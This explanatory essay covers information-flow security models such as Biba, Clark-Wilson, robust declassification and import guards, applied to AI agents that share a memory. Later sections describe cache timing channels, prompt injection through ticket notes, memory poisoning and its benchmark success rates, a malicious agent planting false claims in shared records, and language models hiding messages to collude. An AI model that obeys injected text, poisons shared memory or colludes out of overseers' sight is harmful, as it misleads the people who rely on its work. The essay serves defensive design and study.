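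Moskowitz and Kang report that the random acknowledgements keep the channel's capacity within specified bounds without reducing performance. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) derives an upper bound on that capacity for certain situations and presents a method for sending information through the Pump. If the random delay has a maximum length, the method achieves a positive rate, so it can send any amount of data given enough time. If the delay can be arbitrarily long, the method's rate is zero and it can send only a finite number of bits.

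The difference is plausible because, when the Pump's random delay has a maximum, the accomplice can be certain that any acknowledgement arriving later than that delay could explain was affected by something the high side did. Without a maximum, a long delay could always be chance. The result for unlimited delays is less reassuring in practice, because a finite number of bits may be enough to leak a password, and a real link usually has a timeout that limits the delay.

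Kang, Moskowitz and Lee later extended the Pump to several low senders and several high receivers. In *Covert Channel Elimination Protocols*, Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues implemented several earlier protocols that enforce Bell-LaPadula on a network and introduced a variant called the Quantized Pump. In 2011, *Characterizing the Efficacy* described the Pump as a standard for mitigating covert channels in multilevel systems.

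### How slow is slow enough?

The US Defense Department set limits on covert channels in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, which sorted systems into classes. As Proctor and Neumann summarise them, a class B2 system must avoid storage channels faster than one bit per second and be able to record in its audit log any use of a storage channel faster than a tenth of a bit per second. Class B3 applies the same limits to timing channels. Class A1 also requires the search for channels to use formal methods, though Proctor and Neumann say these tend to miss timing channels. The less strict class B1 doesn't restrict covert channels.

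At one bit per second, the 1,000-character customer record would take more than two hours to leak instead of 12 seconds. But the accomplice may only want to know whether the company suspects a particular customer of fraud, and one bit is enough to answer that.

Proctor and Neumann object to the limits for this reason. They calculate that even a channel so noisy that it carries only a millionth of a bit per second would reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question in about twelve days. They accept slow channels when the data will stop being secret before they can leak, as with some tactical military data, or when the owner can put a price on the data and exploiting the channel would cost more than that. For most other installations, they want no covert channels at all.

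They think this is achievable if each processor works at only one level and the levels share only specially designed disk drives and network units. They reason that sharing a processor between levels forces a choice between efficiency and secrecy. If the processor gives unused time to whichever level needs it, each level's workload affects the others. If it reserves a fixed share for each level, the workloads no longer interfere in this way, but unused time is wasted.

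### Caches and access counts in AI agents' memory

AI agents that share a memory can create the same kinds of channel. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) includes data leakage and timing in a list of threats compiled with the help of generative AI and expert review. The paper scores 16 security frameworks on how well they cover these threats. Coverage of data leakage averaged 1.34 on a three-point scale, well below the expected minimum of 2. These scores show how little guidance designers have, but they don't measure how much information such channels leak.

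A shared cache could create a timing channel. Suppose the company's two agents use the same model server, which stores what it computes for the opening of one prompt and reuses it when another prompt opens with the same text. The server can then start its reply sooner if someone has recently sent that text. An outsider who controls what the support agent sends could test a guess at the opening of one of the operations agent's prompts by timing the reply. The outsider doesn't need a Trojan horse on the high side, because the operations agent fills the cache during its ordinary work. Sending a guess also caches it, so the outsider gets only one clean measurement of each guess until the server discards the cached text. The company could close this channel by giving each confidentiality level its own cache, but the server would then have to repeat some work.

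A store that tracks reads could create a storage channel. For example, it might move an entry up in the search results each time an agent retrieves it and delete entries that no agent has retrieved for a month. When the operations agent opens a public note, the store moves the note up in the results on the agent's behalf, which amounts to a write from secret to public. The support agent can detect the change by running the same search before and after.

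The store can avoid this by keeping separate scores for each level and basing the support agent's results only on the public ones. But it might then delete a public note that only the operations agent still uses. If it kept the note for that reason, the support agent could infer that someone at a higher level had been reading it. The operations agent would therefore need its own copy at secret level, which wouldn't include later corrections to the original.

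Language models may also hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that benchmarks for this kind of collusion now exist.

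## May a high-trust subject read low-trust data under the integrity models?

The answer depends on the integrity policy. Kenneth Biba proposed several in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Strict integrity forbids the operations agent from reading the refund note. The subject low-water-mark policy allows the agent to read the note but lowers it to the note's integrity level, so the agent can no longer change the payment ledger. The ring policy allows the agent to read the note, keep its level and decide for itself what to believe.

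Biba assumed that someone outside the system had already checked that a program behaved properly. He wanted to keep less trusted programs from corrupting it afterwards. They could do this directly, by overwriting its files, or indirectly, by supplying bad data or code that it then uses. He compared the direct attack to an assault with a knife and the indirect one to poison hidden in food. The refund note resembles the indirect attack, since the support agent never touches the ledger. The three policies above all prevent direct attacks, but they handle indirect ones differently.

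### Strict integrity

Strict integrity turns Bell-LaPadula's read and write rules upside down. If I(s) and I(o) are the integrity levels of a subject and an object, then:

- *Read: s may read o only if I(s) ≤ I(o).*
- *Write: s may write to o only if I(o) ≤ I(s).*
- *Invoke: s₁ may invoke s₂ only if I(s₂) ≤ I(s₁).*

Under the read rule, the operations agent can't read the note, because the agent is trusted and the note is untrusted. Passing the data through an intermediary doesn't get around the rule. Suppose s₁ reads o₁ and writes to o₂, and then s₂ reads o₂ and writes to o₃. The rules require I(o₃) ≤ I(s₂) ≤ I(o₂) ≤ I(s₁) ≤ I(o₁), and the same argument works for a chain of any length. Data can therefore never reach an object of higher integrity than the one they started in.

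Invoking a subject means calling it or waking it up. Biba counted this as a kind of modification because it changes what the other subject does next, so the support agent can't even alert the operations agent to a new note. The low-water-mark and ring policies have the same invocation rule, so under them the operations agent may read notes but has to check the store on its own schedule.

The company could apply the read rule to each entry instead of the whole store. Biba's plan for Multics included message segments, shared queues in which every message had its own integrity level. A process could take out only messages at or above its own level. In a note store that worked this way, the operations agent would see entries from the finance team but not from the support agent.

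The store's index would need protection too. Biba required a directory to have an integrity level at least as high as that of anything inside it, because anyone who can change the names in a directory can make a trusted name lead to a different file. If the support agent could edit the index, it could make the entry "finance approvals" point to its own notes.

Biba recommended strict integrity for Multics. He thought it gave the greatest practicable protection and that its simplicity would make it easier to certify. He acknowledged that it prevents a subject from accessing many objects and gives little protection against accidents, since a buggy trusted program can still write bad data to a trusted file.

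### The subject low-water-mark policy

The subject low-water-mark policy replaces the read rule with a change to the reader's level. Any subject may read any object, and after the read:

*new I(s) = min(I(s), I(o)).*

The rules for writing and invoking stay the same, but now apply to the reader's new level. When the operations agent reads the refund note, it becomes untrusted and loses the right to change the ledger. Biba proved that this policy, like strict integrity, guarantees that no chain of reads and writes can carry data to an object of higher integrity.

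He nevertheless called the policy's behaviour "rather disagreeable". A subject can cut itself off from objects it needs to finish its work, and the only way to recover is to restart it. The restart must also erase what the subject has read. Otherwise the agent would regain its old level with the note still in its context.

LOMAC, a later extension to Linux, used a low-water-mark policy and had this problem, which its developers called *self-revocation*. A process could open a trusted file, read something untrusted and then lose the ability to write to the trusted file. The same could happen to the operations agent. It might open the ledger, send a payment to the bank and read an untrusted note before recording the payment. It could then no longer record a payment the bank had already made. Strict integrity would have refused the read, so the agent could still have recorded the payment.

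How often this happens depends on how many low entries the agent reads. If a share *p* of entries is low and each read is an independent draw from the store, the probability that a high subject still has its level after *n* reads is:

*P(level kept) = (1 − p)ⁿ.*

If 5% of entries are low, the probability that an agent keeps its level is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, after 20 reads and about 8% after 50. If each search puts ten entries into its context, the agent reaches 20 reads in two searches. For the agent to have a 90% chance of keeping its level through 50 reads, no more than about one entry in 475 could be low.

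In practice, reads aren't independent. Most notes about refunds come from tickets, so the agent would probably lose its high-trust level on the first refund of the day, whereas it might draft the published refund terms without reading any low-trust entries. The company could exploit this by giving each task to a fresh copy of the agent, so that reading about refunds doesn't affect its other work, but the copy that handles refunds would still be unable to pay them.

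### Lowering the object instead

Biba also considered an *object low-water-mark policy*, under which any subject may write to any object, and the object's level then becomes min(I(s), I(o)). A high-trust subject that reads a low-trust object still drops to the object's level. If the support agent wrote to the payment ledger, the write would succeed and the ledger would become untrusted. Biba rejected this policy because it makes improper changes visible but doesn't prevent them, and because careless subjects could eventually bring everything down to the lowest level.

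An audit version keeps the same record in a separate "corruption level" and blocks nothing. After discovering the fraud, the company could check whether low-integrity data might have reached the ledger, but it couldn't tell which note was responsible, because the corruption level records only the lowest integrity level involved.

These variants use an object's level to describe how far low-trust data may have contaminated it. *Integrity Protection Models*, a set of course slides, distinguishes this from a level that describes how much protection an object needs. The payment ledger still needs a lot of protection after someone writes a false refund into it, because the company relies on it. A single number can't express both the contamination and the need for protection, so a company that wants to track contamination should record it separately from the level that controls who may write.

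### The ring policy and Windows

The ring policy keeps every integrity level fixed and retains the rules for writing and invoking, but drops the read rule, so the operations agent may read the note and then change the ledger. Biba accepted that this leaves the reader responsible for checking what it reads. He compared dropping the read rule to dropping Bell-LaPadula's star property, since in both cases the system would have to rely on unverified programs.

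His MITRE report also describes a high subject that can't avoid reading low data. The kernel, the most protected part of the operating system, has to accept requests from ordinary programs, and each request contains values that the program chose. Biba planned for the kernel to copy these values into its own memory and then check the copy, so that the program couldn't change them after the check. The operations agent should do the same with the refund note. If it checks the note in the shared store and reads it again when it pays, the support agent could change the account number in between.

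Windows has had integrity levels since Vista. *Integrity Protection Models* lists four: low, medium, high and system. An ordinary user's programs run at medium, and programs with administrator rights run at high. Internet Explorer's protected mode ran at low. By default, Windows stops a process from writing to objects above its level but lets it read objects below, and reading doesn't change the process's level. The slides therefore classify the Windows scheme as a ring policy.

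The default limits the damage if a malicious web page takes over a browser running at low integrity, because the browser can't overwrite the user's documents. It doesn't help much if the user downloads a malicious file and opens it in a word processor running at medium integrity. If the file exploits a bug in the word processor, the attacker gains control of a program at that level.

Young says in *Modeling Integrity* that strict integrity is the only one of Biba's policies to have had much continuing influence, and the one people usually mean by "the Biba model". Windows is an important exception. A general-purpose computer has to open files from strangers, and under strict integrity a user would need a low-integrity copy of every program that might open them.

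### Why one level can't serve both purposes

A company might want to give each subject one level for both secrecy and integrity. Biba saw little point in rating people separately for the two, because he thought someone trusted not to reveal information was unlikely to sabotage it. He wrote that "human behavior cannot be so neatly divided". A simple scheme would therefore label the operations agent high, the support agent low, and each object either high or low.

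If L(s) and L(o) are these single levels, Bell-LaPadula and strict integrity together require:

- *Read: L(s) ≥ L(o) for secrecy, and L(s) ≤ L(o) for integrity.*
- *Write: L(s) ≤ L(o) for secrecy, and L(s) ≥ L(o) for integrity.*

Both lines can hold only if L(s) = L(o), which is why nothing can move between levels on a shared scale.

Biba avoided this by labelling objects separately for each purpose. His example was a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, but military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. Almost everyone should be able to read it, and almost nobody to change it. With a single scale, a high label would hide the database from ordinary programs, and a low label would let them alter it.

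With separate levels C for confidentiality and I for integrity, the flow rule for two scales becomes a read rule and a write rule, which Ray (2018), in *CS 556*, a set of lecture slides, gives as follows:

- *Read: C(s) ≥ C(o) and I(s) ≤ I(o).*
- *Write: C(s) ≤ C(o) and I(s) ≥ I(o).*

The table applies them to the company's two agents.

| Object | Support agent (public, untrusted) | Operations agent (secret, trusted) |
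|---|---|---|
| Published refund terms (public, trusted) | read | read |
| Customer record (secret, trusted) | no access | read and write |
| Refund note (public, untrusted) | read and write | no access |
| Activity log (secret, untrusted) | write | write |

Both agents can now read the refund terms and add to the activity log. A single scale would allow neither. Sandhu reports that several operating systems, databases and network products built for the military have implemented the combined rules. Even under these rules, the agents can't pass anything to each other, whatever label the refund note is written under, because the support agent can't write to trusted objects and the operations agent can't read untrusted ones.

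### Lipner's labels for a business

Steven Lipner, who had earlier studied covert channels, tried to apply these rules to an ordinary business. Lipner (1982), in *Non-Discretionery Controls for Commercial Applications*, noted that the lattice model had worked reasonably well on several computers that handled classified information. Businesses had different concerns. According to Young, in *Lipner's Model*, Lipner wanted users to run existing programs rather than write their own, programmers to work on a separate system with test data, and the process of putting a new program into use to be controlled and audited.

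His labels combine levels with *categories*, which are areas of work. One label counts as at least as high as another if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories. This is part of the scheme, as Young lists it:

| Subject or object | Confidentiality | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | low, {production} | low, {production} |
| Production data | low, {production} | low, {production} |
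| Production program | low, {production} | middle, {production} |
| Application developer | low, {development} | low, {development} |
| Program in development | low, {development} | low, {development} |

Ordinary users can read and change production data because their labels match the data's. They can run a production program, which counts as reading it, but can't change it, because its integrity level is higher than theirs. Developers can't read or change production data because their categories differ from the data's. With a single scale, users could run only programs at their own level, and could change any of them.

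The complete scheme has two confidentiality levels with three categories, and three integrity levels with two categories. This allows 2 × 2³ × 3 × 2² = 192 labels. Sandhu notes that Lipner used only nine of them and also needed rules from outside the lattice, such as one that no person may be both a programmer and a production user.

A finished program still has to get from development into production, which is the same upward move the refund note has to make. Young says Bell-LaPadula and Biba's rules offer no obvious way to do this, because the program's label has to change. Lipner gave a few system controllers a special right to relabel programs, an early form of endorsement.

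The controllers have the highest integrity level, so the strict read rule would stop them from reading a program in development. Unless their special right also covers reading, they could promote a program but not inspect it. Lipner's scheme lets low subjects use high objects safely, but it handles the opposite direction by making an exception for people the company trusts.

### Clark and Wilson's certified procedures

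*Integrity Protection Models* explains why integrity requires such trust. The company can prevent a leak by isolating a program after it reads a secret. But isolating a program before it writes to the ledger doesn't guarantee a correct entry, because the program can make up a false one without reading anything. According to the slides, the company therefore has to trust every subject that can change critical data, and covert channels don't matter for integrity, presumably because a program willing to act on a hidden signal could do the same harm without one.

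David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney centred their 1987 model on trusted programs. According to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, the US standards agency NIST's account of a workshop held later that year, they thought earlier research had concentrated on confidentiality because the defence establishment needed it, and had neglected the integrity that businesses needed.

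They divided data into two kinds. *Constrained* data items are those whose integrity the company wants to guarantee, such as the ledger. *Unconstrained* data items are everything else, including whatever a user types. Only certified programs, called *transformation procedures*, may change constrained data. Other programs, called *integrity verification procedures*, check that the constrained data are in a valid state, for example that the ledger balances.

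This means the company would let the operations agent run a particular procedure, such as "issue refund", on particular accounts, instead of giving it write access to the ledger. Even a badly misled agent couldn't delete last month's entries, because no procedure it is allowed to run does that.

The refund note is unconstrained, so it can affect the ledger only through a procedure certified to accept such input. A procedure for refunds might work as follows:

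1. It copies the note and extracts the customer number, the amount and the bank account.
2. It looks up the customer's payments in the ledger and rejects the note if the refund is larger than the amount paid.
3. It looks for the approval in the finance team's own records and rejects the note if there isn't one.
4. It enters the refund in the ledger.

Before the company uses this procedure, a certifier has to establish that running it keeps a valid ledger valid. The requirement is stricter for unconstrained input. For every possible note, including a malicious one, the procedure must either make a valid change or make none. A few hundred test notes can't show this, so the certifier has to reason about the program itself, which is easier if the procedure accepts only a few fields in a fixed format.

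Clark and Wilson didn't provide a method for this reasoning, partly because "valid" means something different in each business and partly because certification happens outside the computer. A bank's rules for a correct ledger don't work for a hospital's drug records, so someone who knows the business has to write them down. The system can enforce a list of certified procedures and the people who may run them, but it can't determine whether a procedure should be on the list. Clark and Wilson did restrict who may decide this, by barring anyone who certifies a procedure from running it. Biba was less specific, since his ring policy only requires that some form of program verification show that readers handle low-trust data properly.

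The refund procedure would have caught the false note in step 3, because the finance team never approved the refund. It would be less reliable if finance had approved a genuine refund and the note changed only the bank account. The new account number could be in the right format and belong to a real account, and the ledger would still balance. The company's data can't show whether the customer asked for the change.

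Clark and Wilson addressed such cases with *separation of duty*, which divides a task among several people so that no one can complete it alone. One employee might enter the new account and another might phone the customer to confirm it. The certifier can check that the procedure waits for the second employee's confirmation, but not that the employee makes the call.

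## When can low-trust data be raised to high trust?

Low-trust data can become high-trust if an authorised party deliberately makes an exception to the flow rule. Computer scientists have set out conditions for who should be able to make such exceptions and how much an attacker may influence them. Meeting these conditions doesn't establish that the data are true, so organisations that import data into sensitive networks also check the content.

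### Endorsement and declassification

*Endorsement* deliberately raises the integrity level of data, and *declassification* deliberately lowers its confidentiality level. The company needs endorsement to pay a refund at a customer's request, and declassification to tell the customer that the money is on its way.

Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) point out in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* that even a password check needs both endorsement and declassification. The guess comes from an unknown person but affects a trusted decision, so the program has to endorse it. The answer "wrong password" reveals a little about a secret, so the program has to declassify it. Cecchetti writes in his dissertation that real systems need endorsement, although traditional information-flow systems give strong integrity guarantees only when programs don't use it.

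Lipner's system controllers and Clark and Wilson's certified procedures were early ways to make these exceptions. A system that allows them no longer has noninterference, since a customer's ticket is supposed to affect the payment ledger. In *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, Askarov and Myers (2011) call it a continuing challenge to define what security remains. In their survey *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands sort the proposals by what a system releases, who releases it, and where and when. They ask whether an attacker could use the release mechanism to extract more than the designers intended. The same worry applies to endorsement, since a low-trust writer might get more data accepted than the company intended.

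### The decentralized label model

In a military system, one authority can decide who may make exceptions, but a business's departments, customers and suppliers don't all trust the same people. Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov proposed the *decentralized label model* for such cases in 1997. Myers developed it further in *Mostly-Static Decentralized Information Flow Control* (1999), partly because people were running more and more downloaded code.

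In this model, each party attaches its own policy to the data. A confidentiality policy names an owner and the readers whom that owner allows. A refund file might carry two:

- *Finance allows: operations, auditors.*
- *Customer service allows: operations, support.*

Only operations is on both lists, so only operations may read the file. If finance adds support to its list, the support agent can read the file too, because customer service already allows it. But finance can't add the auditors to customer service's list. A program that declassifies the file needs the authority of every owner whose policy it weakens.

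Similarly, for integrity, each party states whose influence it accepts. Operations might accept notes from the support agent while finance doesn't. If both departments own the payment ledger, a note from the agent can go into it only after both have endorsed it. "High" and "low" then depend on which party is judging, and two parties that distrust each other can each regard the other as the low writer.

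### Robust declassification

A party with the authority to release data can still release the wrong data if an attacker influences the decision. Suppose a trusted program publishes one field from a customer record and lets the support agent choose which field to request. The company expects the agent to request "refund status", but an attacker who controls the ticket gets the agent to request "home address", and the program publishes it.

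Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed *robust declassification* in 2001 to rule this out. As Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) put it informally in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, an attacker who interferes with the system should learn no more than one who only watches. In their example, a program multiplies a secret number *s* by an untrusted number *u* and publishes the result. If *u* starts at zero, an attacker who only watches sees zero and learns nothing about *s*, but one who changes *u* to 1 sees *s*.

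Cecchetti, Myers and Arden express the condition as a comparison of four runs. Let *t(v, w)* be the record of events when the secret is *v* and the attacker's input is *w*. In slightly simplified form:

*If t(v₁, w₁) and t(v₂, w₁) have the same public part, then so do t(v₁, w₂) and t(v₂, w₂).*

So if the attacker can't tell two secrets apart with one input, they must not be able to do so with any other. The multiplication program violates this condition, because with *u* = 0 it publishes 0 whether the secret is 3 or 5, but with *u* = 1 it publishes the secret. Noninterference compares only two runs. This condition compares four, varying the secret to show whether the program releases anything and the attacker's input to show whether the attacker can change the release.

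Taken literally, the condition is too strict. Suppose a program uses a secret bit to choose which of two messages from the attacker to publish. The attacker learns the bit only if the messages differ. Supplying identical messages is the attacker's mistake and doesn't indicate a flaw in the program. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore add a technical condition that excludes such "inept" attacks.

A programming language can enforce robust declassification by checking labels. A program may declassify a secret only if the secret's owner trusts both the data and whatever influenced the decision to release them.

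### Transparent endorsement

Programmers can satisfy that check by endorsing untrusted input before it affects a release. Earlier languages of this kind didn't limit how secret the endorsed data could be. Cecchetti and colleagues use a sealed-bid auction to show why such a limit is needed.

Alice and Bob send bids to an auctioneer whom they both trust. Each bid has a label that prevents anyone from reading it unless both bidders agree. The auctioneer endorses the two bids, compares them and declassifies the result. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the flow rule lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one", because the new value is as secret as the one it came from. If Alice bids 100, Bob's bid becomes 101, so he always wins at the lowest price that beats hers. Some encryption schemes allow the same attack, since a person can change an encrypted number in a predictable way without decrypting it.

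The auctioneer's mistake is to endorse 101 as Bob's own choice when it depends on a number Bob couldn't see. *Transparent endorsement* forbids this. A program may endorse data only if whoever supplied them could read them, so it may not endorse the result of a blind write. The formal condition reverses the roles of the secret and the attacker's input:

*If t(v₁, w₁) and t(v₁, w₂) have the same trusted part, then so do t(v₂, w₁) and t(v₂, w₂).*

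In the auction, the secret is Alice's bid. Suppose Bob's first input is "101" and his second is "Alice's bid plus one". If Alice bids 100, the auctioneer endorses 101 for both inputs. If she bids 150, the auctioneer endorses 101 for the first and 151 for the second, so the condition fails. If Bob could submit only fixed numbers, two different bids from him would stay different whatever Alice bid, and the condition would hold at the point of endorsement.

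The remedy is to make the bids less secret by letting Alice read her own bid and Bob read his. The flow rule then stops Bob from putting anything derived from Alice's bid into his own, because he could then read it. Kanniwadi and Myers observe that the higher confidentiality label made the program less secure.

Password checkers can have the same flaw. If the guess is labeled secret, faulty code can pass the stored password to the checker as the guess, and an attacker who doesn't know the password gets in.

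The company therefore has a reason to prefer its public note store to the secret queue. The support agent can read what it writes in the public store, so the operations agent may endorse those notes. An untrusted case in the secret queue might contain something its author never saw. For instance, a faulty program at secret level could have filled in the customer's security answer from the customer record, and the answer would then match whoever sent the ticket.

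### Nonmalleable information flow

Cecchetti and colleagues could guarantee robust declassification only in programs that never endorse data, and transparent endorsement only in programs that never declassify it. A password checker does both, so they combined the two conditions into *nonmalleable information flow*, which compares runs step by step. If two attacks have led to the same trusted data so far, the attacker's choice between them must not affect what the next step reveals. If two secrets have led to the same public data so far, the difference between them must not affect what the next step endorses. An attacker can still influence a release, but only through data that the program has endorsed.

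For the company's four labels, this means that a program may endorse public, untrusted data and declassify secret, trusted data, but secret, untrusted data must stay secret and untrusted. The operations agent therefore has to endorse the refund note before mixing it with a customer record, because the result of mixing them is secret and untrusted and can be neither endorsed nor declassified.

Kanniwadi and Myers criticise the 2017 definition because it depends on where endorsements occur in the code. If the auctioneer announced "0" regardless of the bids, Bob's trick would gain him nothing, but the program would still violate the definition. They propose comparing attackers instead. For every attack, there must be an attack by a weaker attacker with the same visible results. Each condition limits the weaker attacker differently:

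| Condition | May the weaker attacker read public data? | May it change untrusted data? |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | no | no |
| Robust declassification | yes | no |
| Transparent endorsement | no | only to values it supplies itself |
| Nonmalleable information flow | yes | only to values it supplies itself |

They also gave a computer-checked proof, for a small programming language, that programs which pass the label checks give a real attacker no more power than one who acts only where the program endorses or declassifies something. An auditor can therefore concentrate on those statements. The proof doesn't cover leaks through whether a program finishes. It also assumes that trust between parties stays fixed while the program runs, which suits an auction better than a memory that a company keeps for years.

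### Guards and import gateways

Governments have long had to move files from less trusted networks into classified ones. They use a *guard*, also called an import gateway or a cross-domain solution, to control what passes between them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) advises blocking all data by default and letting through only known good data that match predefined rules. It lists as one threat malicious software that enters from the less trusted network and then leaks data back through the return path, as the operations agent's plug-in does.

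Ordinary documents are hard to check because their formats are complicated and may contain programs, so guards often rebuild the data in a simpler form. GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025), part of New Zealand's official security manual, explains that converting data to another format can destroy "most malicious active content". For systems classified Confidential or above, agencies must filter imports with a purpose-built product and audit the logs at least monthly, and they should convert data before it enters the network.

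For a refund request, a guard might work as follows:

1. A converter on the low side opens the ticket and copies the customer number, amount and reason code into a simple record.
2. A one-way link carries the record to a checker on the high side.
3. The checker tests the syntax, for example that the customer number has eight digits and that nothing follows the last field.
4. It tests the meaning, for example that the customer exists and has paid at least that amount.
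5. It builds a new record from the values it has checked and passes only that record to the operations agent.

The record has no field for hidden text, scripts or any "approved by finance" in the ticket, so the conversion drops them. The converter is the part most exposed to a malicious file, so the checker treats its output as untrusted. Becrypt's *Enhancing File Transfer Security*, a vendor's page about its own gateway, describes combining conversion with syntactic and semantic checks in this way. According to the page, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) guidance on importing data required this combination.

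A simple record format makes a simple checker possible. A 2017 article from USENIX, a computing association, argues that predictable behaviour requires both a simple format and simple checking code, and recommends records that a program can check one at a time. Some errors, such as a refund total that doesn't match its items, appear only when values are compared. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, written for the US defence research agency DARPA, Bratus recommends that designers list all such relationships between values and generate the checking code from a formal model, because a missed check can corrupt data or create a vulnerability.

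The checks are useless if data can go around them. *Security Anti-Pattern*, a blog post about guards, explains why Bell-LaPadula is a poor way to prevent this. If each stage of the guard has a higher level than the one before, the first stage can skip the filters and write directly to the last, since writing up is legal. Categories can block that route, but a logging program still has to communicate with every stage and deliver its logs to the high side, so data could travel through it. The post recommends *type enforcement*, in which the policy lists which stage may write to which. It also recommends sending the logs through the filters. According to the post, this ensures that every item goes through every filter but can't show that the filters work.

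According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), a gateway takes on the highest classification of the networks it connects, so the guard is itself a high-trust agent reading low-trust data. The company still benefits, because it can examine a small checker like this much more thoroughly than an operations agent.

The NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) warns against treating a single appliance as the way to eliminate risk. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the guidance describes a pipeline that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones. The NCSC is also retiring its original patterns for importing and exporting data.

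### How much influence does the low writer keep?

A rebuilt record still contains values that the low writer chose. If the guard permits only *k* different values and the writer can affect the reader in no other way, the reader can respond in at most *k* ways. The writer's influence is therefore at most:

*log₂(k) bits per read.*

| What the writer may send | Permitted values | Maximum influence |
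|---|---|---|
| 200 characters of free text, from 95 possible characters | 95²⁰⁰ | about 1,314 bits |
| One of 10,000 customers, 500 amounts and 4 reason codes | 20 million | about 24 bits |
| "Approve" or "refuse" | 2 | 1 bit |

Replacing the free text with a record removes about 98% of the possible influence. If the writer can send nothing, silence counts as another value. Influence also adds up over several reads, so twenty-five "approve" or "refuse" messages have more possible combinations than the record in the second row.

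One bit can still be decisive. Suppose a $5,000 refund is waiting with an attacker's bank account already attached, and "approve" releases the money. The bound counts the reader's possible responses but doesn't measure the harm each could do. The company can reduce the risk without reducing the number of bits by changing what the values do. If "approve" sends the case to the finance team instead of paying it, the writer still has one bit of influence but can't use it to release the money.

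The bound also doesn't account for what the writer's choice depends on. If a security code has four digits, the writer can send one of 10,000 values, or about 13 bits. A writer who has to guess the code will be right once in 10,000 attempts, while one who can get it copied from the customer record without seeing it will always be right. The bound is the same for both, and only transparent endorsement rules out the second case.

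### Can a program safely endorse a false statement?

Suppose Bob bids 500 in the corrected auction but has only 50 in the bank. The auctioneer may still endorse the bid, because Bob chose the number himself and could read it. The conditions compare runs of a program with each other, or a strong attacker with a weaker one, so they don't check the data against the outside world. A trusted program that endorsed every public ticket without checking it could satisfy nonmalleable information flow.

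A guard would catch some false tickets, as the certified refund procedure does. But suppose a customer who received a working kettle claims that it arrived broken. The ticket has the right format, the ledger shows the purchase, and the amount matches the price. The customer could read everything in the ticket, and operations has the authority to endorse it. A customer whose kettle was broken could send the same ticket. To tell the two customers apart, the company would have to ask for the kettle back.

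## How do low-trust writes affect AI agents that share a memory?

Low-trust writes can change what AI agents do long afterwards, even if the attacker has no access to the memory itself. Ahn and Chang (2026), in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, tested this with teams of three agents that stored records of their successful work. One malicious agent planted false claims in these records and got its team to give a particular wrong answer to 79% of the medical questions that the team otherwise answered correctly. When it made the same claims openly during the discussion, it succeeded on only 12%.

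### Why is a language model a different kind of reader?

The certified refund procedure copies a few fields from a ticket and ignores the rest, whereas a language model processes the whole text. Dash and colleagues explain that the model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no structural boundary between instructions and data. That sequence includes the company's instructions to the operations agent, the refund note and the customer record. If the note contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*.

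Biba's ring policy relies on someone verifying that a high-trust reader handles low-trust data properly. Nobody can yet verify this for a language model, because it has no list of rules to inspect and slightly rewording a note may change its response.

When a model's context contains text from a customer, a colleague and the company's handbook, the model also can't reliably identify which of them a passage came from. Correctly recording the source of every entry in the store doesn't help if the model then treats all the text alike.

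Finally, agents that read from the shared memory also write to it. The support agent summarises tickets in its own words and signs the notes with its own name. The operations agent may then store a summary of those notes, which hides the origin of an outsider's claim and makes it look like the operations agent's own knowledge.

### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues divide an agent's long-term memory into facts, records of past tasks and reusable procedures. They describe four channels through which text enters this memory. The channels differ in what starts the write and what determines its content.

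The simplest case is an *explicit instruction*, where the agent reads an instruction to store something and stores it as given. If the instruction is in a customer's ticket, the customer controls both whether the agent writes to memory and what it writes. In a less obvious version, the instruction applies only after the user gives some common reply, such as agreeing to a suggestion.

A *standing policy* can cause a write without any such instruction. Developers often ask an agent to save anything important or relevant, using the system prompt, the text that sets up the model for each session. The model then has to judge what qualifies, which an attacker can exploit with a plausible falsehood. For example, an agent that handles refunds has good reason to save a made-up rule about which refunds need approval.

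In *compaction*, an agent condenses a conversation and stores the result, either when the conversation becomes too long for the model's context or when the session ends. Compaction prompts usually don't include instructions to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones, and the model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can therefore repeat a claim in several documents to get it into the summary. They can also make a document long enough to trigger compaction while their text is still in the context.

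After finishing an unusual task or recovering from an error, some agents also write down the steps as a procedure to repeat. If an attacker got the agent to include a harmful step, that step becomes part of the procedure. Agents that revise their own procedures can entrench the harmful step, because they treat every step that ran without an error as confirmed, even one that paid a refund to the wrong account, and build later revisions around it.

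In each channel, the outsider effectively makes a blind write. They can't read the memory or change it directly, but an agent with write permission changes it for them. The access matrix lists the support agent as the writer, so a rule about who may write to the store doesn't apply to the person who sent the ticket.

### How often do planted entries work?

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark called MPBench to measure both the write to memory and its later effect. It contains 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples, and each attack has two stages. In the first, an agent comes across malicious text while doing an ordinary task, such as reading email or running a script. Another language model then judges whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction, verbatim or reworded. In the second stage, a user starts a new session with a related request, and the benchmark checks whether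 the agent's response follows the planted instruction.

In tests of two agent programs, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running the language model GPT-OSS-120B, an average of 50.46% of attacks got into memory, and 41.05% of the resulting entries influenced the later session. Both rates were higher on HERMES. It stored 66.67% of the attacks, compared with 34.25% for OpenClaw, and 64.70% of the stored entries influenced the later session, compared with 17.40% for OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 43% on HERMES and about 5% on OpenClaw.

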